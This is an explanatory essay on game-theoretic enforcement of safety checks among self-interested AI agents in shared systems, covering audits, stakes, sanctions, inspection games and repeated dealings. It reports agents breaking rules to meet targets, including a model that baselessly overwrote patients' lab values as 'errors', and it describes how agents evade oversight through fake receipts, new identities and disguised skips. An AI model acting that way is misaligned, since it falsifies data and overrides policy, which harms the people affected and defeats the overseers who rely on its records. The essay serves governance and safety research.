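# Enforcing cooperation among self-interested AI agents in shared systems

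## Why agents with different owners skip shared safety checks

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out actions for someone, such as buying goods, publishing code, filing documents or negotiating. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents, which act directly on the outside world, with chatbots, which interact only with their users. That outside world now includes many agents that belong to other people. Marketing agents compete for attention on the same social network, coding agents use the same registry of software packages, and an agent at one firm hands work to a specialist agent at another.

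An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it, receives its gains and bears its losses. A shared system is a registry, market, platform or workflow in which agents of several operators act and affect one another. Its rules often require a check before or after an action, such as a log entry, an evaluation or a permission check. The check takes computing time, causes delay and sometimes incurs fees for the operator, while most of the benefit goes to the other participants. Cooperation here mainly means carrying out the required checks, and defection means skipping them and keeping the savings.

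### Without a common owner, compliance has to pay

A company that runs every agent in a system can write a shared safety check into each agent's instructions, test whether the agents perform it and replace those that do not. When the agents have different operators, no one has the authority to do this for all of them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, conclude that remedies that depend on modifying the agents' objectives will probably not help when private, self-interested actors develop those agents independently. Emanuel Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, extends the point to moral instructions. These can help where operators choose to use them, but an open system cannot count on every participant giving its agent the same instruction, or on agents still following an instruction to sacrifice payoff when they are under strong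 pressure to perform.

Agents may skip shared safety checks even when each one faithfully serves its own operator. If the operator doesn't want to spend resources on a check, a faithful agent will skip it. Hammond and colleagues make the more general point that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict when those actors' interests diverge.

The remaining option is to change the agents' surroundings. Chan and colleagues compare the two approaches to road safety, where driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the road. They regard the two as complementary. Speed cameras are most like the enforcement discussed here, because they penalize speeding without trying to change what drivers want. Some checks don't need a penalty, because whoever runs the system can perform them centrally or block any action that arrives without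 them. Checks that run on an operator's own machines are harder to enforce because outsiders can't observe them.

### Ten agents and one registry

Suppose ten agents, each with a different operator, publish and install packages in one software registry. Access gives each agent a payoff of 26 a round. The rules require every agent to check its package for security flaws before publishing, which reduces its payoff by 10. Each skipped check causes a total loss of 20 because flawed packages get through. The ten agents share this loss equally, so each loses 2, including the one that skipped. These figures are invented for illustration.

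If all ten agents comply, each earns 26 − 10 = 16. If all skip, each saves the 10 it would have spent on its own check but loses 2 for each of the ten skipped checks, so it earns 26 − 20 = 6. An agent that skips alone earns 26 − 2 = 24, which is 8 more than it would earn by complying, while each of the nine others drops from 16 to 14.

An agent gains 8 by skipping, whatever the others do. When k of the other nine agents skip, it earns 16 − 2k if it complies and 24 − 2k if it skips.

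| Other agents that skip | Payoff from complying | Payoff from skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | −2 | 6 |

So every operator does better by skipping the checks, whatever it expects the others to do, and all ten end up with 6 when they could have had 16. Game theorists call this a social dilemma: each party gains by defecting, although all are better off if all cooperate. Everyone skipping is also an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. An operator that complied alone would drop from 6 to −2. Universal compliance is not an equilibrium, because any single operator can gain 8 by skipping. Promising to comply does not change this as long as an operator still gains 8 by breaking the promise.

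Divided ownership gives operators a reason to skip safety checks. A skipped check saves the operator 10 but does 20 in damage, spread evenly across the ten agents. A company that owned all ten would bear all the damage, so it would run every check out of self-interest. An operator with m agents bears only 2m of the damage from each check it skips, so it complies if 2m exceeds 10. With six or more agents it runs the check, with five it breaks even, and with fewer it skips. Spreading the same agents over more operators therefore makes the registry less safe.

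In the bottom row of the table, an agent that runs the checks while the other nine skip them earns −2, and would do better to leave the registry. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for governing markets of agents, describes this problem as adverse selection, in which safer agents can lose out to careless ones because rigorous safety checks raise their computing costs and slow them down. It suggests a safety certificate that lets careful agents charge a higher price, but concedes that the costs and risks of complex tasks can't always be estimated in advance.

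The example simplifies in three ways. It leaves out harm to people who take no part in the registry, such as the users of an infected program. If enough of the 20 fell on them, even a sole owner of all ten agents would skip the checks. The example also treats each round as the last, so agents have no reason to fear later retaliation. Finally, it assumes that agents do what most benefits their operators, which looks roughly fair for language models in simple games. Tewolde reports that recent models, with and without extended reasoning, consistently defected in social dilemmas that they played only once.

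### Audits, receipts, sanctions and stakes

To reverse the ranking in the table, the penalty for skipping a check must exceed 8. *Institutional AI*, a governance proposal from January 2026, defines an agent's payoff from an action a as u(a) − S(a), where u is the payoff before sanctions and S is the sanction attached to the action. A sanction can be a fine, a lower reputation, restricted access or exclusion. In the registry, a guaranteed loss of 9 for each skipped check would reduce the lone skipper's payoff from 24 to 15, below the 16 it would get by complying. Sanctions are seldom certain, so the size of the fine needed depends on how often violations are detected.

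An audit examines an action afterward to find out whether the agent performed the check. Auditors can use receipts, which are signed records, verifiable by others, that a stated action or check took place. Tomašev and colleagues would keep these records in an append-only ledger, where each entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint that links it to the previous entry, so that later tampering can be detected. A missing receipt proves a violation only if every relevant action must leave a record, a property called completeness. Even a genuine receipt can be worthless, for instance when an agent runs the security evaluation on an empty file.

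Sanctions also need a target. Chan and colleagues point out that agents are not legal entities, and that one person can hide behind many false identities. They propose identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a person or company that can be held accountable. Access to the name can be restricted to authorised parties. A stake is money that an operator deposits in advance and forfeits if someone proves a violation, which makes it less necessary to find whoever is responsible afterwards. In the version Tomašev and colleagues sketch, an agent must place a bond in escrow before accepting high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence, the bond goes to an insurance pool or the injured party. This shifts some of the difficulty to the overseer, which must judge correctly and resist manipulation.

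### Three reasons for a missing check

The registry's records show that a check is missing but not why. This section has so far assumed that someone chose to skip it for gain, as when the operator profits, but the agent may also have skipped it by mistake or because its training rewarded finishing tasks. A penalty has a different effect in each case.

The table describes the case where the motive is profit. The operator tells its agent to skip the evaluation, or sets a deadline that leaves no time for it and asks no questions. Economists call this moral hazard, where a party has reason to do less because others cannot observe its effort. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls for systems that give agents an incentive to take costly actions that serve the designer's aims, such as the security evaluation in the registry. Sanctions act directly in this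 case because the operator bears them, can compare 15 with 16, and can change the agent's instructions the same day.

An agent can also skip a check without its operator telling it to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent's performance target conflicts with a stated rule. In one, the agent must recruit 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial. The database holds 30 eligible patients and 25 whose laboratory value of 10.5 exceeds the limit of 10.0. One model called the 25 values data-entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them. Across twelve models, the share of runs with intentional violations ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the twelve reached 25% or more.

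Two features of this experiment help distinguish such behaviour from obedience and confusion. First, each scenario came in a version that demanded the outcome and a softer version that only described the target as desirable. Grok 4.20 broke rules in 69.2% of runs with the demand and 56.4% without it, while GPT-5.5 broke them slightly more often in the softer version. Second, models often condemned their own conduct when Li and colleagues later had them judge it, so they could recognise the breach. Training for task completion may plausibly explain this behaviour, but the benchmark does not test that explanation. Its rates also don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, since every scenario sets the target against the rule.

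Training can make agents more likely to break rules even when the training data is unrelated to the setting where the rules apply. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, trained copies of a language model on bad advice and insecure code, then placed them in simulated markets and a shared fishery and told them to follow the local rules. They broke the rules substantially more often than copies trained on good advice and secure code.

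Fines are hard to use against AI agents because they only deter someone who minds losing money. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that an AI agent's preferences emerge from training and that the designer of the incentives does not know them. A fine may have no effect on an agent whose behaviour is geared towards finishing tasks. It still affects the operator, who can rewrite the instructions or switch to another model, and it may affect the developer who trained the model through lost customers. This indirect pressure is slower and works only as well as the operator can steer the agent.

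Agents sometimes respond to payoffs in the task itself. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), models routed a confidential file either to a specialist inside their own organisation or to one at another organisation. The policy allowed the outside route only after approval or an authorised removal of sensitive content. That route earned 10 points, or 9 with approval. As the payoff of the inside route fell from 10 to 2, violations among models given no rule about transfers rose from 0% to 20.8%. Across all payoff levels, these models broke the policy in 12.0% of episodes, compared with 7.0% for models given a brief statement of the rule and none in 384 episodes for models given a detailed one. Clear instructions therefore greatly reduced violations without any penalty. In a shared system, though, the operator writes the instructions and may prefer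 to leave them vague. The payoffs were also only points in a task, and no operator stood to gain or lose from them.

In the remaining cases, an agent skips a check by mistake. Procedures for human staff can run to dozens of pages, and an agent may overlook a step, misread a condition or lose track halfway through. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates such manuals into automatic tests of an agent's recorded actions, such as whether it looked up the inventory before sending a worker to the warehouse shelf. The collection covers 285 tasks in six fields, with some manuals longer than 50 pages. These tests can show that an agent skipped a step but not why, and the same is true of an auditor reading the registry's logs.

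Fines can't improve an agent's memory, but they may also reduce errors by persuading operators to buy more reliable agents or add automatic reminders. Fines for slips that no operator can prevent only make it more expensive to take part, for careful and careless participants alike.

### From cooperative AI to agent infrastructure

The problem of the commons is old, but the research programme applying it to AI agents dates largely from 2020. In December of that year, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues called for a field that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare (*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, 2020). They asked for more work on mixed motives, where interests partly conflict, and named commitments and institutions among the capabilities that cooperation needs. In one of their examples, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the lane. The driver would gladly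 let the cars behind pass if their drivers could commit to not taking the space.

The question became practical when agents began to act through ordinary software. In January 2025 Chan and colleagues listed the external systems such agents would need, including identities, certificates, incident reports and devices that enforce commitments. In February Hammond and colleagues published a catalogue of risks. Skipped safety checks fall under the category they call conflict, which covers failures of cooperation among agents with different goals. They cited an experiment with fifteen language models in which even the most advanced preserved a shared resource in only 54% of cases. They also noted that methods for teaching agents to give one another incentives had so far worked only with fairly simple learning agents and had not really transferred to language models or practical settings. Tomašev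 and colleagues then combined ledgers, stakes, reputation and charges for harm to others in one market design, which they presented as a framework for future large networks of agents.

Many experiments with language-model agents appeared in 2026, including X and Ye and Steinhardt. Policy bodies have also taken up the subject. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo that grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution. The memo recommends agent identities, monitoring and incident reports. It also recommends liability rules, insurance and procurement standards, which put the cost of a skipped check on the operator.

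## Theory of audits and penalties: when complying pays

In the registry, a fine just above the gain of 8 deters skipping only if it is certain to be imposed. Real audits cover only some actions, miss some violations and sometimes condemn an agent that complied, so the fine has to be larger. The usual way to work out how much larger goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modeled offenders as weighing the gain from breaking the law against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to language models.

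### The deterrence condition

Let p be the audit rate, the probability that an auditor examines a given action. Let q be the detection rate, the probability that an audit finds a violation if there was one, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the probability that an audit finds a violation when the agent complied. Let F be the penalty and g an agent's gain from not complying.

A compliant agent pays the penalty only by mistake, with probability p × f. While the other nine comply, it can therefore expect 16 − pfF a round. An agent that skips its check pays with probability p × q and can expect 24 − pqF. Complying is at least as profitable when

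p × (q − f) × F ≥ g.

False alarms make a fine a weaker deterrent, because an agent that might be fined anyway has less to lose by breaking the rule. Suppose the registry audits one package in ten. In those audits, it catches 80% of skipped checks and wrongly fines 5% of compliant agents. Skipping then adds 0.1 × 0.75 × F to the expected fine, so F must be at least 8 / 0.075, or 106.7, about thirteen times the gain. These rates are invented, like the payoffs.

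Doubling the audit rate halves the fine needed to deter violations, and vice versa. Since audits use up resources while fines only transfer money, the policy that uses the fewest resources in principle is to audit rarely and fine heavily. Much of the later theory is about the problems with this policy.

The condition assumes that operators know the rates, care only about average gains and losses, and can't predict which actions the auditor will examine. If the registry audited every tenth package in order, an agent could check only those packages and skip the rest. For this reason, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random sampling in addition to audits triggered by suspicious readings.

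Repeated audits make detection more likely, but they deter repeated violations less than they seem to. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and finds a fault in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.32 in one year and, if the fault stays in place, 0.686 over three. In the registry, however, each unchecked package is a separate violation. An agent that skipped every check for twenty rounds would have an 81% chance of being caught at least once, but it would also gain 8 per round, or 160 in total. A single fine of 106.7 would not cover that, so the registry has to fine the agent for each violation it finds.

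### Violations that look like compliance

*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) derives the same kind of condition for networks in which independent providers earn rewards for supplying storage, wireless coverage or computing power. It divides the gain from cheating by the detection gap, q − f in the notation used here. The highest ratio across all ways of cheating and all circumstances is the penalty needed when the network audits every action. For the registry, this penalty is 8 / 0.75, or 10.7, and it rises to 106.7 when the registry audits one action in ten.

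The fine has to be set for the highest gain an agent can get from skipping a check. Suppose heavy demand for computing power sometimes raises the cost of a security check from 10 to 30. Skipping the check then gains the agent 28, so the fine has to be 373. A fine of 106.7 would deter skipping on ordinary days but not when computing power was scarce, even if complying paid on average.

Fines can't deter a violation that audits can't distinguish from compliance. If an agent runs the security evaluation on an empty file and the auditor only checks for a valid receipt, the detection gap is zero. Qazi proves that no combination of stakes and rewards can then secure compliance if penalties depend only on whether the provider passed or failed, though penalties based on more detailed audit results might. The size of the gap depends on the service. Cryptographic proofs can show fairly reliably that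 a provider still stores a file. For AI inference, auditors sample a provider's outputs, but a cheaper substitute model may produce answers that are hard to distinguish from the promised model's.

Heavy penalties can also encourage precautions that don't improve safety. At a fine of 106.7, a compliant agent in the registry would pay up to 0.53 a round for protection from false alarms, whether or not it made packages safer. Qazi rules this out by assuming that no action both costs more than compliance and fails audits less often.

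### What false alarms cost careful agents

The 0.53 is a compliant agent's expected loss to mistaken fines (0.1 × 0.05 × 106.7). If the registry sets the lowest fine that deters, this loss equals g × f / (q − f). The expression doesn't contain p or F, so only more accurate audits reduce the average loss. Replacing frequent audits with high fines leaves that average unchanged but concentrates the loss on fewer compliant agents, who each pay more.

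| False-alarm rate | Fine needed at an audit rate of 0.1 | Expected loss of a compliant agent per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 106.7 | 0.53 |
| 0.20 | 133.3 | 2.67 |
| 0.40 | 200.0 | 8.00 |
| 0.60 | 400.0 | 24.00 |

A compliant agent earns 16 before false alarms, so in the bottom row it would do better to leave. Qazi's model includes this limit as a participation condition, which requires the rewards to cover a provider's costs, the mistaken fines it can expect, the return it gives up on its locked-up stake, and whatever it could earn elsewhere.

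Auditing every flagged package a second time improves the scheme with little extra auditing. If the two audits err independently and the registry fines only agents that fail both, the detection rate drops from 0.8 to 0.64, while the false-alarm rate drops from 0.05 to 0.0025. The fine has to rise to 125.5, but a compliant agent's expected loss falls from 0.53 to 0.03. Independence is doubtful when both auditors run on the same language model. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* proposes a similar graduated response, in which a weak signal leads only to closer scrutiny, a moderately convincing audit to restricted communication, and strong evidence to sanctions.

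### Stakes that are too small

An effective fine can't exceed what the registry can collect. If each operator deposits a stake of 50 and the registry can seize nothing else, F can't exceed 50, and the audit rate must rise to 8 / (0.75 × 50), or 0.213. If an audit costs 5, the audit cost per agent rises from 0.50 to 1.07 a round, which is still much less than the 10 that each agent gains when everyone complies. But if the stake is below 10.7, even auditing every package would not deter skipping.

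Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, simulate this trade-off for a market in which computing nodes are paid to train image models and generate pictures. In the simulation, the work costs a node about 60% of its revenue, and cheating saves about 80% of that cost. A node that fails an audit loses both its stake and its payment for the task. At an audit rate of 10%, their formula requires a stake of about 3.8 times the revenue from a task if reputation plays no part. Because costs and savings vary, they recommend a stake of 7 times revenue. They estimate that this would be enough more than 99.9% of the time, or about 96% of the time in a simulation where the effective audit rate can fall to around 8%.

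At audit rates below 5%, no stake tested in the simulation was large enough to make cheating unprofitable in 99% of cases. This limit, which Shi and colleagues call an "ungovernable threshold", results from the range of stakes they tested. The stake needed is roughly inversely proportional to the audit rate, and at 5% it exceeds 15 times revenue, the largest value tested. A richer operator could deposit more, but small operators probably could not, so a registry that relies on large stakes instead of audits may exclude them.

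The same paper simulates 100 agents that learn by trial and error over 500 rounds whether honesty pays. Without audits or stakes, 1.2% ended up honest. With stakes and 10% audits, the share was 89.1%. Adding a reputation that affects future income raised it to 95.7%, and auditing everything raised it to 98.8%. In the last round, agents still picked a random action about 2.4% of the time, which would explain nearly all the remaining dishonesty under full audits. The simulation assumes that audits always catch cheating and never wrongly accuse an honest node. It also fixes the audit rate instead of letting an auditor choose it, so it can't show what happens when the auditor has interests of its own.

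### When the auditor decides how often to look

Auditing costs money, so an auditor that is free to choose will audit only when the expected gain covers the cost. Game theorists model this as an inspection game. Suppose an audit costs the registry's auditor 5, and finding a check that really is missing is worth 50 to it, for instance because it receives a bounty. If a share s of checks is missing, an audit brings in 0.8 × 50 × s on average, which covers its cost once s reaches 5 / 40, or 12.5%.

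In the only equilibrium, agents skip 12.5% of checks, and the auditor examines just enough packages to leave them indifferent between skipping and complying. If agents skipped more, the auditor would examine every package, and agents would do better to comply. If they skipped less, the auditor would stop auditing, and every agent would skip. A higher fine lowers the share of packages the auditor examines but doesn't change how often agents skip.

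| Fine | Audit rate in equilibrium | Checks skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| 106.7 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 213.3 | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| 1,067 | 1.0% | 12.5% |

The violation rate depends on the auditor's costs and rewards. If catching a violation were worth 100 to the auditor, agents would skip 6.25% of checks. Halving the cost of an audit would have the same effect.

People follow this logic only partly. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested it with 196 subjects, some of whom could steal from one another while others could pay to inspect them. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes the design in detail. The subjects earned money in a quiz and then kept one role for 30 rounds, with new partners each time. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points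 and paid 10 if it uncovered a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the order varied between groups.

Theory predicted that subjects would steal in 50% of cases under either punishment, while inspections would fall from 83% to 20% when the punishment rose. Inspections did fall, though less than predicted. Thefts also fell, and more strongly, with the harsher punishment cutting the odds that a subject would steal by roughly two thirds. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they reason imperfectly about their opponents. Inspectors kept inspecting even though the higher punishment made inspecting less worthwhile, so subjects could expect to lose by stealing.

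*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015), a follow-up experiment with 200 subjects, changed the inspectors' rewards instead. Higher rewards reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspections, which the theory does not predict. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as the other side's. Software that adapts faster than people could come closer to the theoretical equilibrium, but experiments on people can't settle that. The experiments also tested only error-free inspections.

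Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to a pair of language models, one that writes answers and one that decides whether to challenge them. They add a charge to the auditor for challenging a correct answer. This makes auditing less attractive, though it seems a sensible protection against false alarms. If a perfectly accurate audit costs 5 and the reward for catching a bad answer is 50, then 10% of answers are bad in equilibrium. A charge of 10 for each needless challenge raises that share to 25%.

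They also find that models trained step by step need not settle at this equilibrium, so they add a controller that repeatedly chooses among eight sets of rewards based on how the pair performs on fresh problems. They tested it on programming tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter model in both roles. With the controller, the share of all responses that submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while under two fixed sets of rewards it ended at about 60%. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the share was 56.75% with the controller and 84.00% under the simpler fixed scheme. Part of the improvement came from declining to answer, and the model trained with the controller solved fewer of the 400 problems than the one trained under the simpler scheme. Each method had only one training run. The main limitation is that a single designer trained both models and set both their rewards, which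 no one can do for agents that belong to different operators.

### An auditor who commits in advance

The registry can cut skipping from the fixed 12.5% to zero if its auditor commits to a published audit rate. With a fine of 106.7 and a rate slightly above 10%, every operator does better by complying. The auditor examines about as many packages as it would in the inspection game with the same fine. Operators know that the audits will continue even when nobody skips, so a period of full compliance doesn't make skipping worthwhile again.

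The auditor has an incentive to break that promise because each audit costs 5 and never catches anyone, so quietly stopping would save money. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) notes this problem and adds that when audits are random, outsiders find it very hard to tell whether the auditor is following its policy. If an agent goes a month without an audit, the reason could be chance or neglect.

One remedy is to hand the audits to someone with different incentives. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows for income tax that a government can do as well as under full commitment by delegating audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. A government that keeps control of the audits and only announces a policy based on the same totals does not achieve this. Delegation also has limits. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* studies an authority that sees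 only how many offenders its monitor detects, so it cannot tell whether a low count reflects few offences or little monitoring. A higher expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum intensity of monitoring that the authority can induce.

Software can make the penalty automatic. In the networks Qazi studies, a program on a blockchain deducts the stake after a failed audit, so nobody has to decide whether punishing is worthwhile. Someone still has to carry out the audit honestly, and Qazi assumes that auditors do. A registry could let outsiders count its audits by selecting packages with a public random number and publishing a receipt for each audit.

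If the auditor can commit, it also has to decide whom to audit and how to treat those who pass. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) shows that, under very general conditions, a tax authority that can verify incomes at a cost should audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers whom an audit finds truthful. In the registry, such a reward would work like a higher fine, because an agent that skips risks losing both its stake and the reward. If the stake is capped at 50, a reward of 56.7 for passing an audit brings the total at risk to 106.7, and the audit rate can stay at 0.1. The rewards would cost about 5.4 per agent per round, and a flat participation fee could pay for them without changing anyone's incentive to comply.

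*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) extends these policies to agents that game an automated decision. It derives optimal policies assuming that, when several equilibria exist, agents settle on the one worst for the auditor. It leaves noisy audits and richer penalties as open problems, so it does not yet cover a registry whose audits miss a fifth of violations.

### Audits without fines

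Some shared systems can't charge their users. For example, a non-profit that allocates computing time among its projects may be unable or unwilling to fine a project that exaggerates its needs. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) ask whether audits can still deter such exaggeration.

In one model, a planner gives one indivisible resource to one of K agents in each of T rounds. Each agent knows privately how much the resource is worth to it that round and reports a value. The planner doesn't know in advance how valuable the resource usually is to each agent. It can audit the winner and learn the true value, but it can't take the resource back or demand payment. It can favour or disadvantage agents in later rounds, so an agent caught misreporting risks losing future allocations.

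A planner that audits winners at a fixed rate can reduce lost value only by auditing more. Dai and colleagues design a mechanism that adapts its audits to each agent's history and does far better. The total value lost by giving the resource to the wrong agent stays below a limit that depends on the number of agents, K, but not on the number of rounds, T. The expected number of audits grows at most in proportion to K³ × log T, so the bound for a million rounds is only twice the bound for a thousand. The planner has to estimate how often each agent would win if everyone were honest, but agents may have distorted the reports it uses. The mechanism therefore lets agents flag biased estimates and gives them an incentive to do so.

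The bound is more informative for long runs than for short ones. With ten agents, K³ is 1,000, so over a thousand rounds the bound exceeds the number of rounds unless its constant factor is small. The model also assumes a fixed set of agents that care about the future. An agent that could return under a new name would lose little by being caught. Agents in the model lie about their own needs, which is different from skipping a check and harming others. The May 2026 version of the paper does extend the results to audits that are noisy or that agents can distort.

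An auditor can also make lying less profitable. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers a principal that divides a good among n agents but can audit only some of them. Each agent wants as much of the good as possible. The best policy combines targeted random audits with deliberate departures from the ideal allocation. Making shares depend less on agents' claims reduces the gain g from lying, so fewer audits are needed.

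### Deterring the operator or containing the agent

All these results assume that whoever is penalized notices the penalty and changes course, which an AI agent often can't do. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a proposal for governing knowledge bases that many agents edit, points out that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent sanctioned in one round may know nothing about it in the next. An agent also usually has no money of its own, so only its operator can bear a fine.

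The fine of 106.7 is enough to deter an operator from ordering its agent to skip checks, but it gives an operator whose agent sometimes forgets a check no reason to pay for a more reliable one. A forgotten check saves the operator 8, just as a deliberate skip does, and adds 8 to its expected fines, so the operator breaks even. With a fine of 200, each lapse would cost the operator 7 on balance, and it would spend up to 7 to prevent one. To make operators take full account of the harm to others, which is 18 per skipped check, the registry would need a fine of 18 / 0.075, or 240. Mistaken fines would then cost a compliant agent 1.2 a round instead of 0.53.

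Sanctions can also work when no one responds to them, by limiting what the agent can do. Johnson calls this containment, as opposed to deterrence. Suppose an agent in the registry skips every check and its operator ignores all messages. At an audit rate of 0.1 and a detection rate of 0.8, the registry catches the agent after 12.5 rounds on average, by which time the other nine agents have lost 225 in total. Suspending the agent then stops the damage. If the audit rate rises to 0.213, the registry catches it after about six rounds and the losses fall to around 105. Raising the fine would not reduce them. Containment is therefore a stronger reason for frequent audits than deterrence, because the registry can deter agents with higher fines instead of more audits.

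Johnson proposes sanctions that serve both purposes. They escalate from warnings to limits on how much an agent may submit, then to suspended privileges, and finally to a ban. The system enforces each restriction itself and does not rely on the agent to remember it. Agents and operators can look up their current status, and at the higher levels the system notifies the operator, who can pause and repair the agent. Because a banned agent can easily return under a new identity, Johnson proposes giving newcomers minimal influence and scrutinizing their contributions more closely.

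Johnson's system treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and consistent bias as a sign of intent. An agent that appears to be broken goes into quarantine instead of facing escalating sanctions. Its votes count for less, and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. This spares operators from punishment for software bugs, but it also gives them a reason to make deliberate skips look random. The time limit on quarantine reduces that advantage, since an agent that isn't repaired in time faces the ordinary sanctions. How well this works is unknown. Johnson simulated the wider system with 100 agents, but the simulation never used the graduated sanctions.

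## Theory of repeated dealings, contracts and mediators

The registry can also deter skipping without collecting any money if its agents expect to keep using it. Each agent earns something there every round, and the threat of losing those earnings can replace a fine.

### Retaliation and exclusion

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Suppose that after each round the two play again with probability δ, the continuation probability, and that both follow grim trigger, a rule under which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

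A player that defects gains 1 at once. From then on it gets 1 a round instead of 2, so it loses 1 in every later round that takes place. The next round happens with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and so on, which makes the expected loss δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ). This loss is at least as large as the gain when δ is at least 1/2. The threat is also credible, because defecting is the best reply to a partner that defects forever.

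For cooperation to hold, the players must not know which round is the last. In a known last round both would defect, since no later round remains in which to punish them. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. An operator that plans to retire its agent on a set date has much the same incentive to defect. In the networks that Qazi models, a provider's stake stays locked for a time after the provider asks to withdraw, so the provider still has something to lose during that time.

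In the registry, retaliation takes the form of exclusion. Suppose the registry permanently excludes any agent that fails an audit, with the same rates as before: it audits one package in ten, catches 80% of skipped checks and wrongly fails 5% of compliant agents. An excluded agent earns nothing. A compliant agent loses its place with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a round, so while the others comply, the value V of being in good standing is

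V = 16 + 0.995 × δ × V, or V = 16 / (1 − 0.995δ).

Skipping one check gains 8 and raises the probability of exclusion by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Exclusion costs the agent V from the next round on. Complying is at least as profitable when

0.075 × δ × 16 / (1 − 0.995δ) ≥ 8.

Multiplying out gives 1.2δ ≥ 8 − 7.96δ, so δ must be at least 8 / 9.16, or 0.873. At that value an agent expects to publish for about eight rounds in total. With an error-free audit of every package, a δ of 1/3 would be enough. In the next table, the 80% and 5% stay fixed and only the audit rate changes.

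| Audit rate | Lowest δ at which exclusion deters | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.580 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.873 | 7.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.932 | 14.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 70.0 |

A registry that rarely audits can compensate with a higher fine, but exclusion can't take away more than an agent's future earnings. False alarms make exclusion even less effective. The general threshold is δ ≥ 1 / (1 + p(2q − 3f)), and if f is more than two thirds of q, no δ is high enough, because compliant agents would lose their places so soon that they would do better not to comply.

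In Qazi's model, the stake lost after a failed audit and the discounted loss of future rewards need only reach the required penalty together. For the registry, that penalty is 106.7 at an audit rate of 0.1. At a δ of 0.9, V is about 153, and losing it next round is equivalent to losing 138 today, so permanent exclusion is harsher than necessary. A suspension of 14 rounds would deter skipping, and five rounds would be enough if the agent also forfeited a stake of 50. Qazi's own design uses probation, in which a provider that fails an audit drops to the lowest tier, where rewards can be lower, and has to pass a series of audits to climb back. The condition must hold on every tier, including those where the provider has little left to lose.

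### Cheap new identities

At a δ of 0.9, skipping a check costs an agent 0.075 × 0.9 × 153 = 10.3 in expected future earnings, which is more than the 8 it gains. This assumes that an excluded agent stays out. If a new identity costs 40, the agent will buy one and start again, so its expected loss from skipping is only 0.075 × 0.9 × 40 = 2.7, which is less than the 8 it gains. An agent that skipped every check and bought a new identity each time it was caught would earn about 211 over its expected ten rounds, while a compliant one would earn 158. To deter skipping, a new identity would have to cost at least 118.5.

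By default, a software agent can take on a new identity with almost no effort. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* points out that a developer can copy an agent, change its parameters by 1% and redeploy it with a clean record, and that nobody has settled when a modified model becomes a new agent. A registry can avoid that question by attaching the record to the operator, but operators can also get a clean record by setting up new companies.

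Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation is possible when players can freely change their names. In their model, a large population plays a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Everyone can look up the past behaviour attached to a name, and newcomers replace a fraction α of the players each round. If players can't change names, they can cooperate almost all the time by defecting only against someone who broke this rule in the previous round. If they can, a player can defect, take a new name and pass for a newcomer.

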